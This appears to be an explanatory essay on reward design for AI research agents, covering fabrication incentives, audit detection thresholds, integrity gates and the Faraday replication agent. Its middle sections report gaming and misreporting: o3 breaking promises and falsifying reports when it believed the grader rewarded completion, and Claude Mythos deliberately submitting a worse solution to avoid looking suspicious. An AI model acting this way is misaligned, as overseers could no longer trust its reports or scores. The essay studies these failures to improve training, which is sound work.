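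For *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023), a programmer rebuilt the model from its written description without first seeing the code. The false-positive rate again rose to 67%. In the earlier example with 100 true and 1,000 false hypotheses, that rate would produce about 667 false findings alongside 80 true ones, so only 11% of findings would be true.

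Rebuilding the model also exposed a coding error. In the original program, a laboratory's tendency to replicate could change but had no effect on what it did. In the corrected version, laboratories replicated almost everything for a period, because careless replications had become an easy way to publish. They returned to new hypotheses once their standards had fallen so far that careless new research brought greater rewards. Smaldino and McElreath's conclusion that replication doesn't stop the decline still held after the correction. A grader who scored method by counting replications would have rewarded these laboratories for careless work.

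The evidence from real science is less conclusive. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it did not improve over that period, although statisticians had been complaining about low power since 1962. This is what the model predicts, but it doesn't prove that publication incentives were the cause.

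### What carries over to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. This meets the same three conditions, because attempts vary, their scores differ, and the updated agent inherits the habits that scored well. In a 2019 follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino and two co-authors wrote that the decline requires only a bottleneck in hiring and promotion and a metric people can exploit. Hiring committees select much less directly than reinforcement learning does.

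A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. Suppose that seven of eight attempts fail honestly and score 0, while the eighth invents a result and scores 1. If training compares each score with the average of the other seven, the invented result gets an advantage of 1 and each honest attempt gets −1/7. The update makes inventing results more likely and each honest approach slightly less likely, even if the agent planned none of this.

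In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories can become careless but can't invent data. An AI agent may fabricate results during training, so training can go wrong in a way the model leaves out. But training is also easier to correct than the model implies, because a developer can record and audit every attempt and change the reward the next day, whereas universities can't rerun every experiment by every job applicant.

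The model's trade-off between care and output applies only in some cases. It applies when the grader checks results on the same data the agent searched, because picking the best of many results then inflates the score, and searching further raises the agent's reward more than running a second test. When the grader uses fresh data, a second test can raise the reward by helping the agent choose a result that will hold up.

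### When fabrication pays

A simple calculation shows how good an audit has to be. If an agent gets 1 point for a successful result and 0 for an honest failure, and honest work succeeds with probability $q$, then honest work earns $q$ points on average.

If the agent fabricates a success, an audit catches it with probability $d$ and deducts $L$ points. Otherwise the agent gets the full point. Fabrication therefore earns $(1-d)-dL$ on average, which is more than $q$ when

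$$
d<\frac{1-q}{1+L}.
$$

The table gives the detection rate below which fabrication pays.

| Chance that honest work succeeds | No penalty ($L=0$) | Penalty of 4 points ($L=4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% |

Fabrication raises expected reward most on hard problems, where honest work seldom succeeds. These include the open problems that people most want research agents to work on. A penalty helps a great deal, but it can't make up for audits that almost never happen. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that other researchers replicate less than 1% of psychological research. If a field caught fabrication only 1% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 89 points to deter it on a problem with a 10% chance of honest success.

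Giving credit for honest failures also helps. If a well-conducted study that finds nothing earns $h$ points, the required detection rate becomes $(1-q)(1-h)/(1+L)$. With $q=0.1$ and no penalty, setting $h$ at 0.5 lowers that rate from 90% to 45%. The grader then has to check negative results too, or an agent could earn half a point by skipping the experiment and reporting that it found nothing.

Large penalties do harm when audits raise false alarms. The auditor ReAgent, for example, flagged 16 of 68 sound projects. If an agent lost 4 points each time this happened, honest work with a 10% chance of success would average about −0.9 points per task, so the agent would do better to submit nothing.

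The detection rate is also likely to fall during training. Training reinforces the fabrications that the audit misses, so later attempts will contain more fabrications that are hard to catch. A developer who measures an auditor's accuracy before training may therefore overestimate how well the auditor will deter the trained agent.

### Siding with the grader

An agent may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. This is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, such an agent will act the same way as one that is trying to do what they intended.

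Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Neither set of documents described how a model had behaved.

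They applied this to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted capability and had no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool and then either break the promise or fail the coding task.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
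|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference made by the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four versions of the model, its tendency to side with the grader against users or developers rose on average across 14 kinds of task. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and developers without a grader, which suggests that later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

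The evidence comes from one training run of an old model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain on some of them. The researchers suspect that rewarding outcomes is the main cause, but the o3 run can't test this because there was no comparison run with a method score.

Two other models provide more direct evidence about outcome rewards. The research group Redwood Research had trained both on coding tasks with a reward for passing tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. In the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, the model's belief about the grader shifted one choice of coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points in the trained version and 2 in the original.

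The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so rewarding honest reporting may well improve an agent's conduct. But the same model usually broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded something else. An agent trained with a method score might therefore follow its registered plan only when it expects an audit.

Such an agent could also produce evidence of good conduct to satisfy the auditor. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos. The model had obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A grader who saw only the result would have recorded a believable score.

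### Training Faraday to replicate papers

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* describes Faraday, an agent trained with a reward based on both outcome and method. Faraday regenerates a figure that its developers have removed from a published paper. It runs on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model with public weights. Faraday plans the experiments, instructs Codex and decides what to do with the results. Codex, which runs the much larger GPT-5.5, does all the coding.

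The developers, at a laboratory called Inherent, built 310 tasks from 100 papers. They used the 242 machine learning tasks for training and kept the 68 from other sciences for testing. Each attempt gets an hour and one seventh of a high-end processor. When the original experiment is too large, the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the paper's claim.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.8's predecessor, Opus 4.7, writes a rubric without seeing the missing figure. Faraday never sees the rubric. A judge running GPT-5.5 then has ten minutes to inspect the code, the trace and the original figure, and can rerun the code. It gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria:

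- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements the method in the paper
- whether the agent made good use of its time and computing power
- whether the agent acted with integrity, which includes following its instructions and not cheating

The reward is the average of the five scores. The first two mainly concern the result, and the other three concern the method. The developers trained the agent with a version of GRPO, using ten tasks at a time and eight attempts at each. In later stages, they averaged three judgements of each attempt to reduce noise. They also had the judge identify which steps deserved most of the credit, so that a good final score would not reinforce every step equally. When they removed this step-by-step credit from a late stage of training, the agent's rewards collapsed after about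 50 updates.

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on these. It beat both models on 60% of the 68 new tasks, where its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. On the machine-learning tasks, its advantage came from larger experiments, better support for the paper's claim and figures closer to the paper's. It roughly matched Claude on integrity and on following the paper's method.

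The same kind of judge and rubric produced both the training reward and these results. Over hundreds of rounds of training, Faraday could learn what this judge rewards, while its rivals had no such training. Faraday couldn't read the hidden rubric, but the rewards still carried information about its criteria. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of Faraday's advantage comes from better replication and how much from better knowledge of the judge.

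The developers therefore asked people who had doctorates or were studying for them to rank attempts without knowing which agent had made them. The first study used ten tasks on which the rubric-based judge disagreed with a simpler one. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 0.66 between repeated rankings by the rubric-based judge, 0.30 between two people, and 0.19 between the judge and people. Agreement would probably be higher on less disputed tasks, but averaging three of the judge's verdicts won't remove an error it makes every time.

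The second study compared the agents, using only cases in which the judge had put Faraday at least 0.2 points ahead of both Claude and GPT-5.5. People placed Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 rankings, compared with about 14 expected by chance. This shows that people often agree with the judge about Faraday's clearest wins, but the developers acknowledge that it doesn't show people prefer Faraday on average.

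Some of those wins do look like better science. In one task, the agents had to train a network to produce a precisely timed signal, and training at first failed. Faraday's coding assistant tried to set the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5, working alone, pushed the network towards the desired behaviour and then picked a favourable saved version. The developers chose this example from the cases with the largest differences in score, so it is not typical.

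An experiment with prompts shows in readable form what the reward encourages. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions after reading earlier attempts and the judge's comments. The final version includes sensible rules, such as repeating each experiment at least three times and not choosing a stopping point after seeing the results. It also forbids the agent to finish with more than about five minutes left. Using up the hour is not good science in itself, and according to one of the published rubrics, effort should not depend on time used. The new prompt barely raised GPT-5.5's score, so the habits Faraday gained from training may be harder to put into words.

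The tasks also come from well-known papers whose results the developers expect to hold up. An agent trained only on such papers could learn to assume that published claims are always right. The developers say adding less reliable papers would require judges that can recognise when a result doesn't replicate, and agents that report the failure honestly.

### Averages and gates

Averaging scores across criteria lets an agent make up for dishonesty with good scores elsewhere. Suppose one attempt scores 0.95 on four criteria and 0 on integrity, while an honest attempt scores 0.70 on all five. The dishonest attempt wins with an average of 0.76. An integrity gate sets the total to zero if the agent fails on integrity, so the honest attempt would win by 0.70 to 0.

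Giving integrity more weight can also reverse the order, but in this example its weight would have to rise from 20% to more than 26% of the total. The necessary weight rises with the dishonest attempt's lead on the other criteria. If the honest attempt scores 0.70 on integrity, a weight above about 59% is enough however large that lead is, but it leaves only about two fifths of the total for the other criteria.

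According to Faraday's instructions, fabricated results "will score 0", but because the reward is an average, a zero on integrity alone would lower an attempt's reward by at most 0.2 points. Outright fabrication would usually lower it more, because the judge can see the code and invented results also lose points under other criteria in the published rubrics. Subtler faults, such as choosing a favourable random seed, may lower only the integrity score.

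Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, also use a weighted average without a gate. They train agents that search the web and write reports. If $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight, the reward for a report is

$$
r=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.
$$

They also reward each search or page visit for new information that helps to meet one of the criteria. Their agent averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for a version rewarded only for the final report. The added reward covers the agent's process, but only for its contribution to the report, so the agent gets nothing extra for finding contrary evidence unless a criterion requires it.

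Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, provide a published example of a gate. Their system writes research proposals, and its reward for a proposal is

$$
r=0.85\,g\,\frac{r_{\text{free}}+r_{\text{ref}}+r_{\text{cit}}}{3}+0.15\,r_{\text{proc}}.
$$

An LLM judge rates the proposal's quality to give $r_{\text{free}}$. $r_{\text{ref}}$ measures how closely the proposal agrees with what human researchers later did on the same problem, and $r_{\text{cit}}$ measures the overlap between the two lists of citations. The gate $g$ is 1 if the proposal has the required structure, follows the task, grounds its citations and uses its tools validly. Otherwise $g$ is 0, and the proposal keeps only $r_{\text{proc}}$, a score for following format and tool rules. A judge must also approve the methods of two of the system's three specialised agents.

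This gate stops an agent from using an attractive idea to make up for ungrounded citations. It can't test whether an agent reports experiments honestly, because the system stops before running any. Two of the three scores behind the gate are also biased, because they reward agreement with a human paper. A better idea that no human had pursued would lose points on both.

A gate can hold back training when few attempts pass it. If each attempt has only a 10% chance of passing, all eight attempts in a group will fail 43% of the time. They will then have the same score, so the agent will learn nothing from them under GRPO. IdeaScientist partly avoids this problem by leaving $r_{\text{proc}}$ outside the gate. A gate for honest reporting should cause less trouble than a gate for success, because an agent can pass it even when its experiment fails.

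The other drawback is wrong verdicts. A gate amounts to setting $L=0$ in the fabrication calculation, because a caught agent scores zero with no further penalty. If a dishonest attempt that escapes detection scores 0.95 and an honest one scores 0.70, the gate has to catch more than 26% of dishonest attempts for honest attempts to score higher on average. If it also fails 16 of every 68 honest attempts, as ReAgent did, it has to catch more than 44%. On a hard problem where honest failures score zero, it again has to catch about 90%. A gate therefore works best when attempts that pass it are rewarded for careful work, even if the result is negative.

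### Rules taken from successful runs

Developers can write method criteria themselves or derive them from runs that scored well. Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *ADAPRA*, with agents that enter data-science contests on Kaggle. They started with five attempts at each of 38 easier contests. They gave a language model each attempt's trace and files, told it whether the attempt ranked in the top or bottom quarter for that contest, and had it list behaviours that probably explained the result.

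This produced 906 behaviours. Naik and colleagues kept the good behaviours from top attempts and the faults from bottom ones, and had a model group these 519 behaviours into 17 criteria. They then added two criteria about learning from earlier attempts, for a total of 19. The criteria include sound validation, comparing several kinds of model, and checking the submitted file.

In AdaPRA, a supervising agent applies these criteria during a run, not as a training reward. It executes its own checks and tells the working agent what to fix. In a contest to classify voice clips, a wrong file path made the working agent load every test clip as silence, so it labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown". The agent's trace showed no error, but the supervisor noticed that the predicted probabilities were the same for every clip and tracked the fault to the path.

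On the easier contests, the full system raised an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model from the 44.5th to the 69th percentile of the human leaderboard. About two thirds of the gain came from letting the agent keep its files between attempts, and supervision added 8.2 points. These figures are for the best of five attempts, selected by Kaggle score. With supervision, the average attempt improved from the 51st to the 61st percentile. On 54 harder contests that were not used to create the original criteria, the full system gained 14.8 points. This is some evidence that the criteria describe useful habits and not just luck in the first set of contests.

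The approach can find only habits that are associated with a high rank. Honest disclosure of failed experiments doesn't raise a Kaggle score, so the approach doesn't favour it. The approach also discards good behaviours found in bottom attempts, such as a careful test that led an agent to abandon a false lead, and faults found in top attempts, including any that helped the agent win.

Showing the ranks to the model that lists the behaviours may also bias it. A model shown Agent B's winning recipe and its first-place rank could easily praise B for persistence. With five attempts at each contest, the top quarter is only one or two attempts, and some of these top attempts will have ranked high by luck.

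These gaps matter less in a contest with hidden test data, where the aim is accurate prediction and the leaderboard measures it, than in research where the score is a poor guide to the truth. If reviewers prefer positive results, criteria taken from accepted papers will favour whatever produces them. An agent rewarded for following those criteria would score well on method but make the same false discoveries as an agent rewarded for acceptance.
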